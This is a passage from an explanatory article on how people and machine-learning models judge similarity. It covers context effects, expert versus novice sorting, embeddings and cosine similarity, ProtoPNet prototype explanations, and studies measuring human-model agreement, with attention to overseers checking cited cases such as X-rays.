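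Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible, citing an experiment by Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike in the context of pets than with no context. But they deny that this makes similarity empty. Most similarity judgments combine many properties, and Goodman's analysis leaves out how people combine them. A general claim of similarity can also be useful because it is open-ended. If two things are alike in many known ways, they may well be alike in ways nobody has checked.

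Their main reply is that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are similar. They tested this on 24 students with drawings that could be read in two ways. One looked like a comb whose last protrusion could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Each student saw it beside a drawing with three clear prongs or one with four, and listed what the two drawings had in common and how they differed. Students tended to see three prongs in the first case and four in the second. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions matched the reading suggested by the drawing beside it, and 4.86 matched the other reading.

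The students may have been looking for features they could list as shared, but the effect also appeared, more weakly, in the differences they listed (7.20 to 4.76). With unambiguous drawings, the pattern reversed, and students mostly mentioned features that set the drawing apart from its partner.

This answers the objection that similarity is arbitrary, since someone who knows both items can often predict which respects people will use to compare them. It is less reassuring for an overseer, because the cited case may change how the doctor sees the new one. If an unclear shadow looks like pneumonia only because the X-ray beside it clearly shows pneumonia, the resemblance comes partly from showing the two together. The experiment used students and simple drawings, so it does not show how often this would happen to a radiologist.

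### The effect of the other options

A third option can also change which of two items people choose as more similar to a target. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and varied one of the three.

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation, the diagnosticity principle, is that people give more weight to features that divide the items into groups. When the list included Poland, which was communist at the time, as was Hungary, politics divided the countries and people grouped Austria with Sweden. When it included Norway instead, geography divided them and people grouped Austria with Hungary. By the same reasoning, a feature that everything shares has little weight until the set includes things without it. Tversky found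 that people rated Italy and Switzerland as more alike when the set included American countries as well as European ones.

Substitution is a simpler explanation for the Austria result. Suppose half of people always think a Nordic country is most like Austria, and the other half always think an eastern neighbour is. When the options are Sweden, Hungary and Poland, Sweden gets 50%. When Norway replaces Poland, Sweden and Norway might split the Nordic half, leaving Sweden with 25%. Sweden loses half its support although nobody has changed their mind about how similar any two countries are. Asking people to rank all the options separates the two explanations, because under substitution the share who rank Sweden above Hungary stays at 50%.

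In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) used this test in four preregistered replications. They repeated Tversky's country experiment with 20 sets of countries, and another in which people chose which of three drawn faces was most like a neutral one. The table shows the shifts in percentage points, with positive numbers in the direction Tversky predicted. The choice columns show two shifts because each set has two options that should gain or lose.

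| | Faces, choices | Faces, ranking | Countries, choices | Countries, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiments | 32 and 38 | – | 11.8 and 11.6 | – |
| Dutch students | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 | 5.6 and 9.8 | −1.2 |
| US online workers | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 | 1.2 and 7.4 | 1.2 |

Across the four studies combined, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43), and the effect on rankings was 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25). So the options on offer do affect what people choose, though less than Tversky found, and there is no good evidence that they affect how similar the items seem. A small effect on perceived similarity is still possible. The online workers who saw faces showed an effect even in their rankings, and an earlier experiment by Medin and Kroll found the predicted ranking in 55% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

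The Austria example also shows an unusually large effect, with Sweden's share falling by 35 points, about three times the average shift in the original country experiment. Substitution alone cannot explain these figures. With Norway on the list, 60% chose Hungary, so at most 40% could have ranked Sweden above Hungary, whereas at least 49% did when Poland was on the list. But the experiment had only a few dozen participants, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance.

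Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, argue that the effect is hard to replicate because an opposite effect competes with it. They showed 210 people a target spiral and asked which of three others was most similar to it. Two of the options were equally good matches, one smaller than the target and one larger. The third differed from the target in the same direction as one of these two, its neighbour. When the third spiral was about as close to the target as its neighbour, it drew choices away from that neighbour. When it was clearly a worse match, its neighbour gained choices instead. A second experiment, with 210 people and vertical lines, found the same reversal when the extra line was longer than the target, but the results for shorter lines were unclear.

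Substitution could explain why the neighbour lost support but not why it gained support, because adding a competitor cannot increase support for an option if everyone's preferences stay fixed. If the same happens with medical images, showing a good pneumonia case with a poor one might make the good case more persuasive than showing it with only a normal X-ray.

Context also affects models trained on human similarity judgments. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on people's similarity ratings of medical pathology images and household objects. They varied the rating context, and the models' performance differed widely as a result. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also warn that good performance alone may not show that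 a model represents images as people do. A model trained to match human similarity judgments may therefore be matching the judgments people make in one particular rating task.

### Novices and experts

People's knowledge also affects which relations they can see. Medin and colleagues give the example "a cloud is like a sponge". A typical five-year-old explains that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult explains that both hold water and give it back later.

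The best-known comparison of novices and experts is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course grouped 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. The experts and novices made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average), and both nearly reproduced their own groups when asked to repeat the task.

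The undergraduates and PhD students grouped the problems very differently. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on a slope. Six of the PhD students grouped two problems that looked nothing alike but both called for the conservation of energy, and six also grouped two that called for Newton's second law. The PhD students took longer over their first sort, averaging about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

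In that set, problems with the same objects might also have had other things in common. For a second study, Chi and colleagues therefore wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the physical laws varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end, and needed different laws. They describe how four people sorted this set:

- A novice grouped the problems by their objects and wording. He labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because their text mentioned energy, although both required the conservation of momentum.
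- A fourth-year undergraduate used physical laws but split the groups further according to objects such as springs.
- A graduate student sorted by law and differed from the researchers' own classification on four problems.
- A professor differed on one.

Four people are too few to show how expertise usually develops, and later work weakens the contrast between experts and novices. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, by Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, also found that experts relied mainly on underlying principles and novices mainly on surface features. But surface resemblance clearly harmed the experts' judgments too, and novices could sometimes use principles. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, by Mason and Singh, repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes and reports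 findings that differ from those of Chi and colleagues.

An expert overseer can therefore still be misled by a cited case that merely looks right. The PhD students also took longer. If underlying similarities take more time to see, an overseer in a hurry may have to rely on appearance, though the study did not test this.

### What a cited case leaves open

If the caption is only "similar case", the overseer has to decide what "similar" means. With case E on the screen, one doctor might accept the match because the patches look the same, while another might reject it because the new patch touches the heart and the old one does not. Both are correct in different respects, so there is no single human standard for judging whether the software chose well.

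Saying how two examples are similar gives the overseer something to check. A doctor can look at the images and confirm or reject the caption "In both images, the patch touches an organ and blurs its edge", which would make F a sensible choice despite its appearance. This may not be enough for someone without the relevant knowledge. Chi and colleagues told their participants to sort problems by method of solution, and the novices still grouped problems about discs together. The caption would have to name something the overseer can recognise.

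It would also have to be faithful to the model. A person who writes it after looking at the pair may name a similarity that played no part in the software's choice.

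## What counts as similar inside a model?

To write a faithful caption for a pair of X-rays, someone would have to know what the model treats as similar. This follows from what training rewards and from the formula used to compare embeddings, though nobody specifies it directly.

### What training rewards

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. For each training image, the loss depends only on the image's embedding and its label. If X-rays A and B in the first table, at (7, 6) and (9, 9), swapped embeddings, the total loss over the training images would stay the same because both are labelled "pneumonia". But B would become the nearest neighbour of the new X-ray at (6, 5), and A would drop to third place. Training can therefore reduce the loss by separating pneumonia from normal, regardless of which pneumonia cases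 lie close together. The embeddings usually still reflect some similarities that people would recognise, because a network tends to give nearly identical images nearly identical embeddings.

Long training can remove much of that order. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that when training continues after a network already labels its training images correctly, the embeddings of each class shrink towards their average. According to *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), the spread within classes approaches zero relative to the distance between class averages. If every stored pneumonia X-ray lies within a hundredth of a unit of (8, 8), the software will still return a nearest one, but which one it returns will depend on tiny differences that may mean nothing to a doctor. Collapse can also destroy information that other tasks need, as earlier work cited in *Quantifying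 the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) found. A doctor needs such information to find a neighbour with the same *kind* of pneumonia.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) tests whether models trained on broad labels still separate the finer groups within them. It trains prototype models on labels such as "tree", then checks whether the prototype chosen for a pine is also a pine. Its own model did substantially better than the comparison models, so training on broad labels need not erase the finer groups. It is less certain whether people would find the chosen pictures similar, because the paper used two automatic measures of visual similarity instead of human judgments. Collecting human judgments was not feasible, according to the paper.

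Other kinds of training don't use class labels. In contrastive training, as in the image model SimCLR, software makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes those of different pictures apart, even when the pictures show two patients with the same disease. Similarity then depends on the features that survive the alterations, so colour should count for less than it does to a person.

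Image-text training, as in OpenAI's model CLIP, moves each picture's representation closer to that of its caption. Pictures with similar captions therefore tend to have similar representations. Anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption, including words printed on it, can affect its representation.

### Distance and angle

The same embeddings can give different neighbours under different formulas. The first table used Euclidean distance. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, seen from the point (0, 0), and ignores their lengths:

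cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here |x| is the length of x, and x · y is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose another new X-ray has the embedding (5, 4).

| Stored X-ray | Diagnosis | Embedding | Distance from (5, 4) | Angle | Cosine similarity |
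|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | (7, 6) | 2.83 | 1.9° | 0.999 |
| B | pneumonia | (9, 9) | 6.40 | 6.3° | 0.994 |
| C | normal | (4, 4) | 1.00 | 6.3° | 0.994 |
| D | normal | (2, 1) | 4.24 | 12.1° | 0.978 |

The nearest neighbour is C, a normal X-ray, when measured by distance, but A, which shows pneumonia, when measured by angle. Cosine similarity can also be high when nothing in the collection is close. The far-off X-ray at (60, 50) points in the same direction as the original one at (6, 5), so its cosine similarity to A is above 0.999 even though A is 69 units away.

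If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the case with the highest cosine also has the smallest distance. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that SimCLR and CLIP scale their embeddings to length 1 during training.

That paper replies to *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, in which Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that cosine similarity can be arbitrary. They studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. A user at (3, 1) and a film at (4, 2) give 3×4 + 1×2 = 14. If we double the first number of every user and halve the first number of every film, this user moves to (6, 1) and the film to (2, 2), which still gives 6×2 + 1×2 = 14. All the other predictions stay the same too, but the angles between films change. Suppose two other films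 start at (2, 2) and (1, 3). Before the rescaling, the film at (2, 2) is 18° from the one at (4, 2) and 27° from the one at (1, 3). After it, those angles are 18° and 17°, so its nearest film has changed.

One common form of training does not determine which of these scalings the model ends up with. Another produces a unique scaling, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best similarities. They proved their results only for linear models, and expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but blames the mismatch between training on dot products and then comparing angles. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles. Fixing the lengths at 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale, except in special cases, but the cosine still measures only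 what training put into the embeddings.

### ProtoPNet, step by step

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the prototype model from the first section, using the task of identifying 200 species of bird. The researchers intended the model to match the way people explain such identifications.

1. **Patch embeddings.** A network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which stands for one patch of the photograph.
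2. **Prototypes.** Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length as a patch embedding. Training adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Besides correct labels, it rewards having some patch of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species, and keeping all patches far from the prototypes of other species.
3. **Similarity scores.** The software compares each prototype with all 49 patches and keeps the highest score.
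4. **Projection.** During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species. Every prototype then corresponds to a real patch that the software can display.
5. **Weighted sum.** For each species, the model multiplies the similarity scores by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

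The score for a patch z and a prototype p is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the Euclidean distance between z and p, and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Suppose z is (0.5, 0.3), p is (0.4, 0.1) and ε is 0.0001. Then d² = 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the score is log(1.05 / 0.0501) ≈ 3.04, using natural logarithms.

Chen and colleagues use the squared distance, and *This Looks Like That, Because... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does the same when describing ProtoPNet. Some later papers write the formula with the plain distance, which would give 1.70 in this example. Both versions rank patches in the same order for a given prototype, but they produce different scores, and those scores enter the weighted sum.

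The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. In one of the paper's examples, a sparrow's head scores 3.954 against a prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from a different sparrow. With ε at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In another example, a woodpecker's head scores 6.499 and its wing 4.392. With both weights at their starting value of 1, the two patches add 10.891 to the total for that species. A match with another species' prototype starts with a weight of −0.5, which the last stage of training pushes towards zero.

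This design reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues also inspected various prototypes and report that the patches nearest to each one generally show the same thing, such as albatross heads or the yellow stripes on a warbler's wing. Training favored patches that distinguish one species from another, and a prototype could do that without matching anything a birdwatcher would name, so this consistency was not guaranteed.

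The patch on the screen may also differ from what the model compared. To display a match, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest values. But Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that a single cell can depend on the whole photograph. They examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. One ProtoTree explanation seemed to compare two tree branches, but the model was also using the birds. Imprecise rectangles like these often made the models appear to rely on the background more than they did. An overseer might therefore reject a sound match because the rectangle was in the wrong place.

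### An early test of "this looks like that"

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argued that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if patches that are similar in the model also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They designed an experiment to challenge each condition, using ProtoPNets trained on the same 200 bird species.

Patches that a model scores as similar do not always look alike to people. Researchers took photographs that a ProtoPNet labelled correctly and changed some pixels by amounts too small to see, choosing the changes so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change and the stomach afterwards, with an even higher score. The label stayed correct, so checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On 200 photographs,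 the researchers could move at least one of the five best matches in 99.5% of cases with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Someone could manipulate an explanation in a similar way to mislead an overseer.

Ordinary photographs don't contain changes chosen for this purpose. The second experiment tested the other claim, that patches look alike to the model whenever they look alike to people. It used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. The researchers compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone. They then gave the model compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. In their examples, the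 two versions looked almost the same, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression, and other prototypes often took its place. Training data could end up with a similar pattern by accident if a hospital collected its pneumonia X-rays from one source and its normal ones from another.

The model had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of test photographs, one compressed in the same way as the training photographs and one with no compression. The last two columns show the results when the researchers instead compressed training photographs at random, so that compression no longer indicated the species.

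| Base network | By species: compressed test | By species: uncompressed test | At random: compressed test | At random: uncompressed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Without the compression clue, the first set of models lost a third or more of their accuracy. Yet their explanations had shown only birds' heads and wings beside similar ones, with no sign that compression mattered. Random compression made the similarity scores steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

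A few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim of "exactly when", but the experiments do not measure how often the matches mislead people in normal use. The researchers judged resemblance by eye, whereas later studies have asked people to rate prototype matches. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototype explanations are generally useful, and say that ProtoPNets usually make decisions people can understand. They found the first result unsurprising, since neural networks were already known to be vulnerable to such changes. The compression result worried them more, because real data contain many kinds of noise. Mismatches that are easy to spot in images of birds may be harder to spot in medical images.

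### What remains unsolved

Researchers have since developed many variants of ProtoPNet, known together as part-prototype models. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on these models from 2019 to 2025 and lists the mismatch between the similarity the models compute and the similarity people judge among the open problems.

The similarity score has no clear meaning because the viewer cannot tell from a high score whether the model matched colour, shape or texture. This is the same problem as with the red, round objects in the first section. One variant, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture, but does not separate those two from each other. Another, ProtoConcepts, displays several patches for each prototype. This makes the common pattern easier to see, but the viewer still has to guess what it is.

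Some prototypes have little to do with the task. Early models often learned prototypes of the background. A more recent one, trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in the benign pictures. People can inspect the prototypes and remove irrelevant ones, and some systems retrain the model on their feedback. But Elhadri and colleagues note that accuracy can suffer if the features a model relies on do not match human intuition. Training the same model again can also produce different prototypes, so an explanation may depend partly on chance.

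Progress is hard to judge because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these explanations. Many use automatic measures, such as whether a prototype consistently matches the same body part. The survey reports that tests with experts on real tasks are widely considered best, but that researchers rarely run them because of the cost.

### Images that match only for the model

Pixel changes can make a model identify a bird's stomach as a head, but the picture as a whole still looks like a bird. Model metamers, a more extreme case, are artificial inputs that have almost the same embedding as a natural image or sound, however different they seem to a person. The name comes from research on perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

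In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by adjusting random noise until its embedding at a chosen stage of a network closely matched that of a natural image. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, such as types of animal or vehicle. They tested ten image classifiers in two experiments with 22 and 21 participants.

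People could recognise metamers made from a network's early stages, which keep most of the picture's detail. Recognition declined through the later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks still gave these metamers the same labels as the original images. Networks trained without labels, including SimCLR, had the same problem, so classification training cannot be the only cause. Training networks to resist small pixel changes made their metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural images.

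How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that part of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of each network rather than from the task they all learned. A follow-up study, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), supports this explanation. It found that people could more easily recognise images made to match several networks at once.

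If a late-stage metamer were added to an image collection, a search using that stage's embeddings would probably rank it as the nearest neighbour of its original, ahead of every real photograph. A small distance between embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee that people would see a resemblance. But real collections contain real images, and metamers don't show how often two real images have similar embeddings without looking alike.

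### Matches on irrelevant marks

Two real images can also belong to the same class, look alike and lie close together, yet owe their closeness to something irrelevant. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this with X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions, and a method that divides a similarity score among pairs of regions in the two images. In the two pairs of COVID X-rays they show, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. The model was right that the cases were alike, but for the wrong reason. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

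A doctor who saw such a pair would probably compare the lungs. The diagnosis of the cited case would be correct and the lungs might well look alike, so nothing would seem wrong. The problem appeared when the researchers trained a COVID classifier on these embeddings. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, which hid a serious weakness. The classifier made no errors on images from one large American collection, all of them COVID-free, but it wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 COVID-free images (40%) from a second collection, which came from many sources. With so few images, the exact rate is uncertain.

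The irrelevant feature depended on the kind of training. For a pair of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and a similar model, Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's behaviour to its captions, since text and faces often help to match a picture to its description. They attribute the other two models' behaviour to cropping, because a person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it and is enough to identify two crops as coming from the same picture.

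To test whether these features affected results, the researchers trained classifiers on each model's embeddings and changed the test pictures so that the features no longer helped. For trucks, they put the logo on every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on all | Fish: original | Fish: people in all |
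|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The drops in accuracy were mostly consistent with the similarity scores. CLIP lost accuracy when every truck had the logo, while the two models that relied on the trucks lost almost none. The ordinary classifier, trained on labels, was generally more stable.

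Measuring distance between raw pixels has the same problem. The researchers also tested a system that flags factory products as defective if their photographs are far from all stored photographs of good ones. It relied partly on fine pixel noise unrelated to defects. When they shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out this noise, the system missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

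Once the researchers knew what a model was matching, they could often correct the model. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text raised its accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, without lowering its accuracy on the original pictures. Blurring the factory photographs before comparing them restored most of the defect detector's performance.

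## How far do human and model similarity judgments differ?

A model can match pictures on features people ignore, such as logos and compression traces, but these examples don't show how often this happens. Researchers measure the gap between human and model similarity judgments by giving both the same pictures or words and counting how often they agree. The result depends heavily on which items they compare, and most studies use items that are much less alike than a new case and the case cited to explain it.

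### One triplet, worked through

In the most common test, a triplet judgment, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, in effect choosing the two that are most alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that, unlike a rating scale, this task doesn't require people to agree on what each number means.

To get a model's choice, software computes the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings. The two pictures with the highest similarity count as the matching pair, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose a lizard has the embedding (2, 4), a leafy plant (1, 3) and a dog (4, 2).

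| Pair | Dot product | Lengths multiplied | Cosine similarity | Picture left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard and plant | 14 | 14.14 | 0.99 | dog |
| lizard and dog | 16 | 20.00 | 0.80 | plant |
| plant and dog | 10 | 14.14 | 0.71 | lizard |

The model's odd one out is the dog, but most people would probably choose the plant because the other two are animals. The numbers are invented, but *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake by a real image classifier, which placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

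A model that guessed at random would match a person's choice one time in three, so the chance level is 33.3%. The highest possible score is below 100% because people disagree. Suppose that for one triplet, 60% of people choose the plant, 25% the dog and 15% the lizard. A model gives only one answer per triplet, so it can match at most 60% of people, by choosing the plant. The noise ceiling is the average of these best scores over many triplets.

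Much of the research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Its triplets range from easy (cat, dog, candelabra) to hard (knife, table, candelabra). The psychologists who collected the judgments asked for 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the highest achievable score at 67.2%. A score of 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing (33.3%) and the highest achievable score.

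### Correlations between ratings

In other studies, people rate the similarity of every pair in a set. The researchers rank the pairs from most to least similar, once by the human ratings and once by the model's, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. This method, representational similarity analysis, also works when a company keeps a model's embeddings secret, since the model can rate the pairs itself. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) use it that way in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

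Rank correlation and odd-one-out accuracy can give different impressions of the same model. In the lizard example, people might rank lizard and dog as the most similar pair, lizard and plant second, and plant and dog third. The model swaps the first two pairs, so its rank correlation with people is 0.5, which looks like partial success. In the odd-one-out test, the same similarities lead the model to choose the dog instead of the plant, which counts as a wrong answer.

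### Training mattered more than size

In a 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 1.46 million human judgments of THINGS triplets, collected from 5,301 online workers, to find out what makes a vision model's choices more like people's. A model's odd-one-out score barely correlated (0.099) with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, made no visible difference either.

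Training networks of the same architecture with different objectives substantially changed how well they matched human similarity judgments, while changing the architecture but keeping the objective made little difference. For instance, SimCLR matched people better than Barlow Twins did, although Barlow Twins was the better classifier. Of the two, only SimCLR is trained to push the representations of different pictures apart.

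Training data mattered too. On triplets where people would be expected to agree strongly, models trained on ImageNet made many errors, while models trained on captioned pictures, or on a far larger set of labelled pictures, made almost none. But the models trained on captioned pictures did well on animals and were among the worst on vehicles.

Part of the gap seems to come from how much weight a model's embeddings give to each kind of information. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which mixes and rescales the numbers in an embedding, to some of the human choices and tested it on pictures they had held back. The models trained on the largest datasets then scored between 60% and 61.5%. The image-text models among them had similar scores, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers concluded that scaling alone was unlikely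 to close the rest of the gap.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A random THINGS triplet shows three different kinds of object, so it can't test whether a model and a person agree about two pictures of the same kind. The second paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025 according to Google DeepMind (2025), introduced a dataset called Levels to separate these questions. It contains judgments from 473 people on ImageNet photographs, with five people judging each triplet. There are three types of triplet:

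- **Broad:** three pictures from three different categories.
- **Fine:** three pictures from the same category.
- **Class boundary:** two pictures from one category and one from another.

The table shows how often unmodified models chose the same picture as most of the five people.

| Model | Training | Broad | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
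| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | matching pictures to text | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | pictures without labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | pictures without labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| *Agreement among people* | – | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

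The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. Models can score higher than this, because the majority's choice is easier to predict than an individual's. In the lizard example, a model that chose the plant would match only 60% of individuals but would nearly always match the majority of a large group. Models given further training on human-like judgments in fact scored 65.7% to 68.6% on the broad triplets.

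Most of the models did about as well as people at class boundaries. This is unsurprising for the three ViT classifiers, which were trained to separate those classes. The same classifiers were barely better than guessing on broad triplets. The largest of the three had the best score of all at class boundaries and the worst on the other two types of triplet. Classification training doesn't reward the judgments those two types require.

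Training networks on Ecoset instead of ImageNet had mixed effects on how well they matched human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested four older networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection designed to make models' vision more like people's. The Ecoset versions matched people better than the ImageNet versions in six of twelve comparisons, including three of the four on broad triplets, although the researchers concluded that they generally did worse. ImageNet's biggest lead was on triplets at class boundaries, where ResNet-50 scored 91.9% with ImageNet training and 63.9% with Ecoset, but those triplets are built from ImageNet's own classes.

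The models' uncertainty was also a weak predictor of which comparisons people find hard. People took a median of 2.0 seconds over class-boundary triplets, 3.1 over fine ones and 3.3 over broad ones, and they took longer when they disagreed more. A model's uncertainty can be estimated from its three similarities, commonly by making the probability of each pair proportional to *e* raised to the power of its similarity. For the lizard triplet, this gives a 39% chance that the dog is the odd one out, 32% for the plant and 29% for the lizard, which is close to a guess. On broad and fine triplets, the correlation between this kind of uncertainty and people's response times never exceeded 0.19 for the unmodified models. At class boundaries it ranged from 0.21 to 0.43. A similarity score shown beside a cited case may therefore be a poor guide to how obvious the resemblance will seem.

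### Asking a model directly

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's general-purpose models by showing them three pictures and asking which was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% on broad triplets, 58.8% on fine ones and 89.2% at class boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9%. They emphasise that both fell short of the models with further training, especially on broad triplets. But Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority about as often as a typical person did on broad triplets, and was less than five points behind on fine ones. The gap seen in 2022 had narrowed considerably by 2025, at least for models that answer questions about pictures.

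Asking a model to rate similarity is different from measuring the distance between embeddings, as a nearest-neighbour search does. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of 30 kinds of rock. Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of photographs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ordinary classifiers, the researchers measured the distance between embeddings. When they averaged the scores for each pair of rock types, the vision-language models correlated best with human judgments, followed by CLIP and then the classifiers.

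The correlations for individual pairs of photographs were modest for every model, probably in part because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which makes the data noisy. But an overseer looks at one pair at a time, and a strong correlation between category averages is weak evidence that a model and a person agree on any single pair.

The study also examined which visual properties the models shared with people. For each model, the researchers used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched that space to fit the human one as closely as possible. The first three columns of numbers below show correlations with the human dimensions.

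| Source of the similarities | Lightness | Shininess | Red–green hue | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ratings) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (ratings) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| CLIP (embeddings) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 classifier (embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| People (ratings) | – | – | – | 83.5% |

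Two rocks that CLIP places close together may match in lightness and shine but differ in hue. A model with a low correlation for a property may still have information about it. GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions instead of eight.

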